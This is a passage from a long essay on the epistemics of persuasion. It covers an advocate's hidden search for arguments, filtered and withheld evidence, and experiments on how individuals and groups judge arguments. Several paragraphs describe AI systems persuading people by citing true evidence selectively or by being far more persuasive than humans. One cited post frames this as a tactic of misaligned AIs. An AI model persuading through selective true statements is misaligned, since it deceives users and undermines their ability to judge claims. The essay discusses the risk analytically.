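| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 75% | 44% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 67% | 22% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.14 | 53% | under 1% |

The listener might hear the same argument, word for word, in all three cases. Only the search that produced it differs, and she usually can't see that search. If she always responds as though the advocate had made one try, she becomes 75 per cent confident every time, and an advocate with 20 tries can make her that confident of a false claim 88 per cent of the time. She judges arguments as well as she did before, but she is mistaken about how this one was found.

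The mistake can turn the listener's gain from listening into a loss. In the earlier example, she hears 100 messages, 60 of them true. She gains 1 unit by accepting a true message and loses 4 by accepting a false one, so she needs to be more than 80 per cent sure before she accepts. If every speaker makes one try, a convincing argument raises her confidence from 60 to 82 per cent. She then accepts 18 true messages and 4 false ones, for a net gain of 2 units. If every speaker makes 20 tries, she hears convincing arguments for nearly all the true messages and about 35 of the false ones. If she accepts all of these, she loses about 80 units overall. Had she known about the 20 tries, she would have been only 63 per cent sure of each message and accepted none of them.

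Lazy human speakers are near the top of the table, but a large language model can draft 20 arguments in a minute or two and keep the best. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation a brain or machine needs to find a persuasive message as a main difficulty of persuasion. When less computation is needed, advocates of both true and false claims find good arguments more often, so a convincing argument becomes weaker evidence that its conclusion is true.

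The illustration probably exaggerates how quickly this happens, because it assumes the tries are independent. In practice, an advocate's later ideas tend to resemble the earlier ones, and 20 drafts from one model may amount to far fewer than 20 independent tries. But true claims may not start with a threefold advantage. People may expect such an advantage too readily. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) found that senders wrongly believed their truthful messages would persuade more than their lies.

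### When extra tries do no harm

Suppose a listener can check every step of an argument, so that no argument for a false claim will convince her, however many the advocate tries. A convincing argument then shows that the claim is true, and extra tries only make it more likely that someone finds the argument for a true claim. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, no correct calculation gives ten cents as the price of the ball, so it doesn't matter how long the person explaining the sum spent preparing, or whether she wanted a particular answer.

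Most subjects fall between this case and the original example. Suppose each try has one chance in a thousand of producing a strong argument for a false claim, and still a 0.3 chance for a true one. After 20 tries, the likelihood ratio is about 50, so the listener can justifiably go from 50 to 98 per cent confidence. After a thousand tries, the ratio is only about 1.6. Demanding listeners are therefore well protected against an advocate of ordinary persistence, but one who can search with little enough effort can still get past their standards.

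An advocate's failure to find a strong argument is also evidence against the claim. An advocate who makes 20 attempts to find a strong argument for a true claim has less than a one in a thousand chance of finding none. A listener who learns that such an advocate found none should therefore lower her confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent. But the advocate has no reason to tell her that the search failed.

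A weak argument can reveal that the speaker failed to find a stronger one. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tries to explain why mildly favourable arguments sometimes lower people's belief in the conclusion. In its model, listeners take into account that the speaker is trying to persuade them. If a lawyer's best point is that the accused was always polite to his neighbours, the jury may reasonably conclude that the lawyer had nothing better. The same remark from a neighbour with no interest in the case would count slightly in the accused's favour. A tireless persuader should therefore keep quiet unless it has a good argument, but with enough tries it can usually find one.

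### Filtered evidence

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses a salesman, whom he calls the clever arguer, to illustrate the same problem. The salesman is selling a box that might contain a diamond. The law requires him to say only true things, but not everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty boxes do. This is real evidence, but if he has enough signs to choose from, it seems that he could lead a buyer to believe anything.

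Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has to take into account both the blue stamp on the box and the fact that the salesman chose to mention it. His simpler example is a coin that comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both kinds equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

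The same true sentence can support very different probabilities, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. If he had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they were, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability is 89 per cent. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6 per cent. If he picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59 per cent.

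Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three doors hides $100,000. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another to show an empty room. The contestant should switch if the host always opens an empty door, but not if the host does so only when the contestant has already chosen the door with the money.

In real arguments, people seldom know the speaker's rule for choosing what to say. They have to guess it from the speaker's interests and from how much he would have said in other circumstances. Even an ideal reasoner may find this hard. Abram Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* presents a mathematical result that poses a problem for the Bayesian treatment, and connects it to uncertainty about logical truths.

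Courts deal with the selective presentation of evidence by hearing two opposing arguers. The theory, as Yudkowsky describes it, is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and that between them the prosecution and the defence have a motive to present all the evidence. He thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less well when a problem has many sides or an answer that nobody has thought of.

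In the worked example, adding an advocate for the other side, also with 20 tries, would also correct the listener's overconfidence. About 88 per cent of the time, both sides would find a convincing argument, and the listener would be back at 50 per cent. In nearly all the other cases, only the side with the truth would find one. Hearing both sides thus protects the listener from being talked into a falsehood, but most of the time she still has to examine the content of the arguments, because finding both convincing gives her no evidence for either side.

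Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments, since anybody can point out that the speaker selected them. People who dislike an argument on a familiar question usually know their own side's best points already. They have no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding further facts that support their side, and the blue stamp is still evidence. The warning about filtering applies mainly to someone hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only.

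Many people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are in this position. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post about AI systems whose aims conflict with those of the people they serve, suggests that such systems may seldom need to lie, because they could highlight many pieces of evidence and leave out the rest. The post does not try to prove this, but Yudkowsky's coin shows how it could work, since the report of three heads is true.

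### What economists say about withheld evidence

Economists have studied speakers who can't lie but can withhold information, such as a prosecutor who shows a judge only the incriminating evidence. In the simplest models, staying silent doesn't help them. Suppose sellers can prove, at no cost, the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 10. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average quality of 5.5, so sellers at 6 and above would do better to show their proof. Buyers would then assume that the silent sellers average 3, which gives those at 4 and 5 a reason to show theirs. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent, and buyers infer the quality of those goods from the silence.

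*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) sets out this reasoning but notes that the speaker may not reveal everything when the listener has only a few actions to choose from. If a judge can only convict or acquit, for example, the prosecutor has no reason to show more than a conviction requires. The argument also assumes that buyers know how well informed the sellers are. A listener who doesn't know how many times an advocate looked for arguments can't draw the same conclusion from what the advocate leaves out.

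Models of hidden search come closer to the listener's situation. In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014), an advocate privately runs one imperfect test after another and may hide the unfavourable results. He can still persuade a decision maker if the tests are precise enough and he shows enough favourable ones. Similarly, the listener in the worked example can insist on four convincing arguments. An advocate who makes 20 tries will find at least four 89 per cent of the time if the claim is true, but only 13 per cent of the time if it is false. If she gets four, she can be 87 per cent confident in the claim.

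But she has to know roughly how long the search was, because with 100 tries an advocate would find four convincing arguments for a false claim 99 per cent of the time. Felgenhauer and Schulte similarly find that persuasion becomes impossible if the decision maker can take in only a limited number of results and the advocate has too much at stake, because he would keep testing until he had the required number anyway. A chatbot for which another try takes almost no computation is in much the same position as this advocate, and it can put a great many factual claims into a single conversation.

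Hidden search can leave the listener better off. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the advocate designs his own tests and can hide their results. He persuades less often than he would if he tested in public, and the listener gets better information. Her decisions also improve as the advocate's stakes rise. A wary listener ignores any result that the advocate could have gotten by repeating a sloppy test, so he has to offer her better evidence.

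This protection depends on listeners being as wary as the models assume. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested this assumption in an experiment where one player, the researcher, could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and another, the evaluator, decided whether to approve the result. The paper reports that researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but evaluators departed from it significantly, and researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

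Ten clean drug trials are overwhelming evidence of safety if they were the only ten run. But if a company had run 50 trials of a harmful drug, about 25 would have come out clean by chance, and publishing ten of those would be no evidence of safety. According to Herresthal (2020), several companies have promised to register their trials and report the outcomes in open databases, after criticism of selective reporting. She cautions that the benefit to regulators is less certain than it seems, because companies may respond strategically. Still, readers can use a register to see how many trials were run, while readers of an argument have no comparable record of how many attempts preceded it.

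### Whether to ignore arguments altogether

If a listener can't tell how an argument was found or whether its premises are true, she may do best to ignore it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained that few people have the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, but soon decided that the skill would be a disaster for most people.

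Alexander's main evidence was his own reading. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and after them the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other eccentric historians, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. One might trace the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe professors of archaeology instead.

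He called this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should keep the opinion he started with. In Hahn and Oaksford's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1. His test for this is good, and anyone can use it. A reader who finds five incompatible theories equally convincing knows that at least four of them are false, without finding the error in any of the arguments.

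The test shows that Alexander was a poor judge of one subject, and he limits his own policy accordingly, trusting his reason in most other matters. But he also claims that for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy. His support for this claim is much weaker. He observes that he could out-argue most uneducated people, and he suggests that terrorists are often engineers because clever people who have never been fooled by an argument have not learned to distrust arguments. If convincing arguments were generally no more likely than unconvincing ones to have true conclusions, people would have gained little from arguing. The students who rated Dave's arguments could tell an argument based on fifty experiments from one based on a single experiment, even if they could not have judged Velikovsky's.

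A person who ignores arguments must also decide whom to believe. Alexander relies on historians and doctors because they have examined many arguments that he can't assess. The responsible doctors he describes aren't persuaded by an exciting new study, because so many studies are wrong, but they change their practice after repeated studies and reviews. Deferring to such experts is an indirect way of listening to arguments. It usually works, but it fails when the experts are wrong. In the early twentieth century, anyone who followed this policy would have sided with the geologists against Wegener.

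The philosopher Ari Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, extends the worry from a few treacherous subjects to argument in general. He expects AI to become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and thinks training difficulties make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. He argues that if highly persuasive AI-generated arguments are everywhere, people lose their justification for beliefs they have formed through argument. He adds that such systems may encourage people to reason towards conclusions they already want.

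Deller calls the loss of justification undercutting defeat. Someone who sees a red wall has a reason to believe that it is red. If she then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, she loses that reason but gains no reason to think the wall is white. Similarly, learning that an advocate made 20 tries lowers the listener's confidence from 75 per cent back to 53, close to where she started, without giving her evidence that the claim is false.

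The problem could spread beyond conversations with machines. If Martin gets his case for Brooklyn from a chatbot, Sarah hears it from someone she trusts who believes it himself, and she has no sign that a chatbot searched for it. Colangelo and Galli describe a similar danger in scientific work. Language models can defend a hypothesis and its opposite equally eloquently, so researchers may mistake a plausible presentation for evidence.

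How much justification people lose depends on how persuasive AI systems are when they argue for true claims and for false ones. A system that could convince anybody of true claims but seldom of false ones would make arguments better evidence. Deller's conclusion therefore needs both of his premises, and only the second concerns truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives the second premise some support, because it found that arguing for a true claim helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones. But AI persuaders may still be more convincing when they argue for true claims than for false ones. Deller's argument also doesn't apply to reasons that a listener can fully verify, such as the sum for the bat and the ball.

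Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, is less alarmed about AI's persuasive power, since research suggests that AI is about as persuasive as people in many contexts. He worries more that a few powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. This would weaken the kind of protection that courts get from hearing two sides. A listener who distrusts a single arguer will look for a second opinion, but that helps her less if the same company's systems supplied both.

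### What refusing arguments costs

The case for listening to arguments goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. According to Dutilh Novaes (2023), Mill thought disagreement does people good because a challenge forces them to examine their own beliefs critically. She thinks he expected too much of argument alone. In two real cases she discusses, arguments helped people make a breakthrough in their thinking, but only in favourable social conditions. Even so, people who refuse to consider any argument give up this chance to discover their mistakes.

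Whether the listener gains by ignoring arguments depends on whether she can check them. With speakers who make 20 tries each, the listener with 100 messages saved about 80 units by ignoring arguments she couldn't check. If she could have checked them, so that no false message came with a convincing argument, she would have lost about 60 units by ignoring them, nearly all she could have gained. A sensible listener would therefore be most guarded on unfamiliar subjects where she has to take the premises on trust, and much more open where she can test them.

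People may not be so discriminating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that if AI becomes better than humans at arguing for arbitrary views, people might grow stubborn and sceptical towards arguments in general. AI persuasion could then do harm without changing anyone's mind, because people would ignore useful things that AI might help them learn. Their decisions would be much worse if some new ideas called for a major change of plans. Alexander also saw a drawback to distrusting arguments. He thought that people who never learn to distrust them are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can find out when something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

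Refusing to listen to arguments also doesn't make a person independent, because she still has to get her opinions from somewhere, and an AI system might be the most convenient source. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, considers what could happen if people came to treat these systems as colleagues or companions and defer to them. If advertising funded the systems, as it has funded search engines, whoever paid the most could control their biases. Someone who had stopped listening to arguments would have few ways of noticing this.

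## Experiments on how individuals judge arguments

The argumentative theory predicts that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. Testing this requires people to judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as somebody else's. Otherwise, they might reject more of other people's arguments simply because those arguments are worse.

### An argument returned to its author

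In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used choice blindness, a technique in which experimenters secretly replace a person's answer with a different one. In an earlier survey of moral opinions that used the technique, many participants missed the switch and then defended the opposite of what they had first said.

In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five short logic problems. For each, they chose one of five answers and wrote their reason. In a problem of this type, a shop sells apples, none are organic, and the participant must choose what follows about the shop's fruit. The right answer is that some of the fruit isn't organic. Many people are tempted to answer that none of it is, which doesn't follow because the shop may also sell organic pears.

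The participants then saw all five problems again and could change their answers. Each problem came with a reminder of their earlier answer, plus a different answer and a reason for it, supposedly from another participant. On the fourth problem, the researchers switched the two answers. They told participants who had answered wrongly that they had chosen the right answer, and those who had answered correctly that they had chosen the most common wrong one. They presented each participant's own answer and reason as someone else's.

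At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. They left those who had out of the main analysis, since someone who recognises her own argument isn't judging it as a stranger's. The second experiment used the same trick with 174 new participants.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| *Among those who had not noticed:* | | |
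| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Had the right answer after writing their argument | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after judging it as another person's | 62% | 64% |

Participants who missed the switch rejected more than half of the arguments they had written a few minutes earlier, and they rejected bad ones more often than good ones. The researchers call this pattern selective laziness, meaning that people let their own weak arguments pass but examine other people's more carefully.

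The second experiment added a stage to test whether a second look at the problem was enough to produce this result. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer as they wrote. Among those who later missed the switch, 53 per cent had the key problem right at first, and 43 per cent after writing their argument. While writing, they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (24 per cent) as a wrong one (20 per cent). Their answers improved only when they judged the argument as another person's.

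The improvement is smaller than it looks, however, because the two answers shown on the switched problem always included the right one. Choosing between them at random would have raised the first group from 41 to 50 per cent correct, and the participants did only somewhat better than that. About two in five of those who had solved the problem gave up their right answer for a wrong one that they believed was theirs.

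The rejection rates also reflect both how strictly participants judged arguments and how attached they were to their own answers. Participants who rejected the stranger's argument were keeping an answer they believed was their own, which people generally like to do. This attachment cannot explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, but they could have done that by comparing the two answers and ignoring the reasons. It would be a cleaner test to show people their own argument without telling them they had given a different answer.

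### The people who noticed

Excluding the people who said they had noticed the switch, about half the sample, is a more obvious worry. In both experiments, people who had solved the problem were more likely to say they had noticed (64 against 41 per cent in the first, and 61 against 30 per cent in the second). The main results therefore come disproportionately from people who had got the problem wrong. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, raised the possibility that some of them weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

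The researchers had little choice about excluding participants who said they had noticed the change, and they probably excluded too many rather than too few. Only 32 per cent of these participants in the first experiment and 40 per cent in the second could say which problem had been altered. Inattention alone also would not have made people better than chance at picking the right answer. But the exclusion limits the finding to people who didn't recognise their own argument minutes after writing it. People who had thought hard about their argument might have found it just as convincing when it was attributed to someone else.

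Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest study is *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025), which reports two preregistered experiments on moral consistency with much larger samples, of 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population. In both, people were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's judgements than in their own.

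This result supports the asymmetry, but not the idea that laziness explains most of it. Participants spent longer on other people's judgements, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the difference. Making participants socially accountable for their judgements, which should reduce self-serving reasoning, had no effect.

People can also correct themselves to some extent when their own arguments aren't disguised as someone else's. The abstract of *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people's moral judgements became more consistent when they evaluated the same cases again. Participants showed no such gain on a second look at the logic problems, but they had to use that second look to defend an answer. In a piece carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo concluded from the selective laziness study that people should examine their own political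 arguments as carefully as their opponents'. That lesson doesn't depend on why reasoning evolved.

### Which arguments change people's answers

Being strict with other people's arguments is useful only if people still accept the good ones. In 1999, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people problems in reasoning and decision making, showed them arguments for and against the textbook answer, and had them answer again. On several problems, people were more likely to move towards the textbook answer than away from it. On others, including some about base rates (how common something is in general), they showed no clear tendency to move towards it. People move towards the right answer more readily on logic puzzles. Trouche, Sander and Mercier found in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that many individuals gave up a wrong answer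 after reading an argument against it.

Stanovich and West relied on a principle from the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, that the better people understand a correct rule, the more readily they accept it. They suggested that this principle could also help settle which rules are correct. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle: I understand it, but don't accept it*, saw little evidence that anyone could use it for that purpose. His doubt also matters for the argumentative theory, because researchers who identify good arguments by seeing which ones people accept can't then cite that acceptance as evidence that people recognize good arguments. Logic puzzles avoid this circularity because a proof shows which answer is right, regardless of what people think of it.

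Most questions that people argue about can't be settled by proof, so social psychologists usually have a test group pick the strong arguments. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo did this in 1984 to find out when people respond to the quality of arguments and when they respond only to the number. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of their study, participants read a case for making students pass an exam before they could graduate. The researchers told some participants that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) notes that there were either three or nine.

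When the exam was ten years off, participants agreed more with nine arguments than with three, and quality made little difference. When it was to start the next year, their agreement depended on quality, and extra arguments increased it if they were strong but reduced it if they were weak. Petty and Cacioppo argue that the results differed because people think arguments through when the outcome affects them and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a long list of reasons must contain some good ones.

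Knowledge has a similar effect to motivation. Wood and her colleagues found that readers who could recall a lot about a subject responded to the quality of a message, while those who could recall little responded to its length. A long message made up of mediocre arguments would therefore be most persuasive to people who neither know nor care much about the subject.

Chaiken (1980) found that the number of arguments swayed readers who were more involved, while less involved readers responded to how likable the speaker was. This seems to contradict Petty and Cacioppo's later experiment, but their involved readers also agreed more when they had more strong arguments, so the findings conflict only if Chaiken's arguments were weak. A reader who thinks carefully about the arguments has better grounds for agreeing after six decent reasons than after two.

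It is less clear which quality of the arguments these readers were responding to. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, which examines how Petty, Cacioppo and their associates built their messages, concludes that they confused how strong the arguments were with how favourable they were to the proposal. A student may dislike an argument for the exam because it mentions a consequence she doesn't want, even if that consequence really would follow. So the experiments show that attentive readers can separate messages that impressed a test group from messages that didn't, but they provide less evidence about whether such readers can spot a bad inference.

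### Speakers whom listeners distrust

If people judge arguments on their merits, a good argument should persuade them even when it comes from someone they distrust or think incompetent. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave undergraduates strong or weak arguments from a more or less expert source. The quality of the arguments swayed students when the issue affected them personally, and the expertise of the source swayed them when it didn't.

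Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that respect for a speaker should influence how much effort people put into understanding the speaker's reasons. For a given amount of effort, however, people should judge those reasons similarly whoever is speaking.

*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Trouche, Shao and Mercier, 2019) reports four experiments with arguments that prove their conclusions, such as the arithmetic that solves the bat-and-ball problem. The researchers varied how much participants trusted the source of an argument and also looked at how confident they were in the answer it challenged. Participants who were sure of a wrong answer were as open to the proof as those who were unsure. Trust sometimes made a difference. From reaction times and performance on further problems, the researchers inferred that trust had changed how often participants considered an argument,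 not how they judged it when they did.

Mercier and Sperber later wrote that the manipulation of trust "did not seem to affect" how people evaluated the arguments. This is correct in their narrow sense of evaluation, but a reader could easily miss that distrust sometimes had an effect. People who don't go over a proof often enough to understand it won't be persuaded by it, even if they would have judged it fairly.

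The researchers suggest that people may also be able to judge non-demonstrative arguments objectively, but these experiments didn't test that. People are often right to consider the source of such arguments. Hahn's students, for example, were right to trust *Science* over a circular email, because Dave's argument depended on whether the experiments had taken place.

### Young children and Maya villages

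The adults in these experiments probably didn't learn to judge arguments entirely at school, because children show some of this ability before school age. Three-year-olds showed some skill in the experiment with the dog, and in 2018 Thomas Castelain, Stéphane Bernard and Mercier reported signs of sensitivity to arguments in two-year-olds.

Castelain, Mercier and colleagues also tested four- to six-year-olds in a traditional Maya community in Guatemala. The researchers chose this community because anthropologists had described parents there as relying mainly on authority and seldom reasoning with children. The children preferred a claim backed by a strong argument to one backed by a weak argument. In a separate test without arguments, they believed a dominant character over a subordinate one. When the two cues conflicted, the children sided with a subordinate character who gave a strong argument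 over a dominant one who gave a weak argument or none.

Studies of Maya children provide better evidence than studies of Western children on whether people learn the skill from their culture. If children learned it mainly from parents who argue with them, Maya children should have been worse at it, or at least more likely to defer to power. But children in every society hear adults give each other reasons, so the study does not rule out learning.

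These arguments were also very simple. In the dog experiment, the better reason was that the speaker had seen the dog go that way. A three-year-old who prefers this reason has understood that seeing is a way of knowing, which is impressive at that age, but she is still taking the speaker's word for what he saw.

### Arguments that people want to reject

Maya children had no stake in where an object was, and few adults care whether a shop's fruit is organic. People may judge arguments much worse when they have a position to defend. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. All of them read about two studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study supporting their own side better conducted and more convincing, and both reported holding their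 original views more strongly afterwards.

In a 2006 study, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked participants to be even-handed in judging arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger, and they spent longer on those they disagreed with, largely to dispute them. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose their own side. Those who knew most about politics were among the most biased.

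Neither result shows by itself that people were being unreasonable, since anyone with good grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a single study that contradicts it. Bias is harder to excuse in judgements of logic, where people are told to assume that the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows, but it appears there too. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), a report of four experiments, found that political views affected how people judged syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) about politics, but not syllogisms about other things. Rewarding participants for accuracy did not remove the effect.

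Older research on belief and logic suggests that the bias comes mostly from people accepting arguments for conclusions they agree with, whether or not the arguments are valid. They are more careful with conclusions they reject. Selective laziness predicts this, because people who agree with a conclusion have little reason to check the reasoning behind it. This would mean that opponents judge an argument fairly well and that supporters are most likely to accept a bad one.

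Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann tested how people judge the kind of argument they meet on social media. The main finding of *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* is that people can tell good arguments from bad ones, but their ratings depend even more on whether they already agree. FORRT's replication atlas records one successful replication, from the same group.

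In a follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 Americans said how far they agreed with eight political claims, then rated one argument for each on a scale from 1 to 6. The good arguments gave evidence that consistently supported the claim, while the inconsistent ones also included some evidence against it. On average, people rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher. Ratings were 1.2 points higher when participants completely agreed with a claim than when they completely disagreed. A participant would therefore typically have rated an inconsistent argument for a claim she firmly believed about half a point above a good argument for a claim she firmly rejected.

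The comparison between 1.2 and 0.68 partly reflects the researchers' choice of bad arguments. The inconsistent ones were not terrible, since they began and ended with evidence for the claim, and some readers may have taken the contrary evidence in the middle for balance. Worse arguments would have widened the gap in quality. The more informative result is that the two effects simply added together. People who rejected a claim rated every argument for it lower, but they still preferred the good ones, and the researchers found no sign that they were better or worse at telling good arguments from bad.

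This gives decent support to the claim that people respond to quality, but it doesn't fit the prediction that opponents are more discerning. Using a different analysis that sorted ratings into just two classes, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that people told good arguments from bad ones better when they believed the conclusion. They suggest that the results differ because the two methods make different assumptions about the rating scale. So far, selective laziness has better support on logic problems than on political arguments.

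The bias does not seem to be limited to one topic or to less intelligent people. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found it in 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, report that more intelligent people show about as much of it as others. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a study of how people judge fallacies, describes mixed evidence on whether a reflective style of thinking reduces the bias.

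Researchers disagree about why people favour arguments that fit their existing views. One account is that people use reasoning to protect the conclusions they want, and another is that they simply judge a new argument by how well it coheres with what they already believe. *Reasoning about climate change* compared people who had time to deliberate with people who answered intuitively. It found no distinctive support for the first account and partial support for the second. That support held for arguments against climate change but not for arguments in favour. The second account is close to the coherence checking that Mercier and Sperber regard as part of epistemic vigilance.

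### Moving in the same direction

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has raised a different objection to the more pessimistic reading of this research, which is that Lord, Ross and Lepper had no comparison group. They gave everyone the same mixed evidence and asked people how far their views had changed. Coppock and Andrew Guess ran large experiments that randomly assigned people to receive different information or none, one of which adapted the death penalty materials from 1979. They found no sign that people's views moved away from information they disliked. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), Coppock argues from many such experiments that the same information moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar, usually small, amounts.

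People can rate an argument in a biased way and still be moved by it. Suppose one person thinks a claim 20 per cent likely and another thinks it 80 per cent likely, and both receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 33 per cent and the second to 89 per cent. They still disagree, and the first may well rate the evidence as weak, but both have moved towards the claim. A low rating is therefore a poor guide to whether an argument has had any effect.

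Coppock's finding is evidence against the claim that people respond to unwelcome arguments by holding their original views more strongly. It does not show that they respond to the right features of an argument. Two groups would also move in parallel if they believed everything an experimenter told them, or if they were equally impressed by long words. To show that people are good judges, experimenters have to vary the quality of the argument as well as the side it supports. On the whole, the experiments that did this support the theory when the problems have provable answers. With political arguments, they suggest that people are modestly sensitive to quality but also strongly prefer their own side.

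### Judging inferences and judging facts

Almost all of these experiments tested whether people can judge how well premises support a conclusion. In the logic problems, participants took the premises as given and did not have to check, for example, whether the apples were really not organic. Deans-Browne and colleagues told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, not to find out whether it was true.

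Participants in the persuasion experiments had no way to check the facts. Petty and Cacioppo's strong messages relied on statistics and research results, and their weak ones on opinions and examples. The university was not really planning to introduce the exam. The statistics had the most effect on the students who read most carefully, because they noticed that figures, if true, would be better evidence than anecdotes. Careful reading made them less likely to be persuaded by weak arguments, but more likely to be persuaded by strong arguments with invented premises.

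An experiment on how people judge facts would keep the inference the same and vary whether the premises are true. One group might read a true claim that a drug passed fifty trials, and another group the same claim about a similar drug whose trials never took place. If people are good at detecting false premises, the second message should persuade them less. None of the experiments described here made that comparison, so a participant could have done well in all of them and still believed any plausible figure a speaker made up.

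## Experiments on group discussion

In most of the experiments on individuals, people read an argument and had to judge it as it stood. In a discussion they can object, ask for a clearer explanation and perhaps hear a better argument. If people are lazy about their own arguments but strict with other people's, they should solve many more problems together than alone, as long as somebody disagrees with the usual wrong answer.

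### The Wason selection task

Psychologists have often tested this with a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The proposed rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four?

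Most people choose the A and the 4, or only the A. The right choice is the A and the 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 and the K can't break it, because the rule allows a consonant to be paired with any number.

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil asked students to discuss the task in small groups, and 70 to 80 per cent solved it. Only 10 to 20 per cent of these or similar students solved it alone. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite two later studies with smaller gains, from 9 to 50 per cent and from 20 to 63 per cent.

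Groups do well on such problems largely because a member who has understood the answer can convince the rest, even if nobody else supports it at first. Psychologists call this "truth wins". It is typical of intellective tasks, which are problems whose answer people can demonstrate to one another. On questions of taste or judgement, groups tend to adopt a view that about two thirds of their members already hold. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin compared many kinds of task and found that the harder an answer is to demonstrate, the more initial supporters it needs to prevail.

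"Truth wins" can't explain all of Moshman and Geil's result. If each student has a 10 per cent chance of solving the task alone, 41 per cent of groups of five will include at least one who can (1 − 0.9⁵). If the chance is 20 per cent, 67 per cent will (1 − 0.8⁵). Since 70 to 80 per cent of groups succeeded, some probably worked out the answer during the discussion, even though no member knew it beforehand.

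### Arguments or confidence

A member with the right answer might also prevail because she sounds surer than everyone else. If so, the others would follow a confident person who was wrong just as readily. Trouche and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in four experiments published in 2014.

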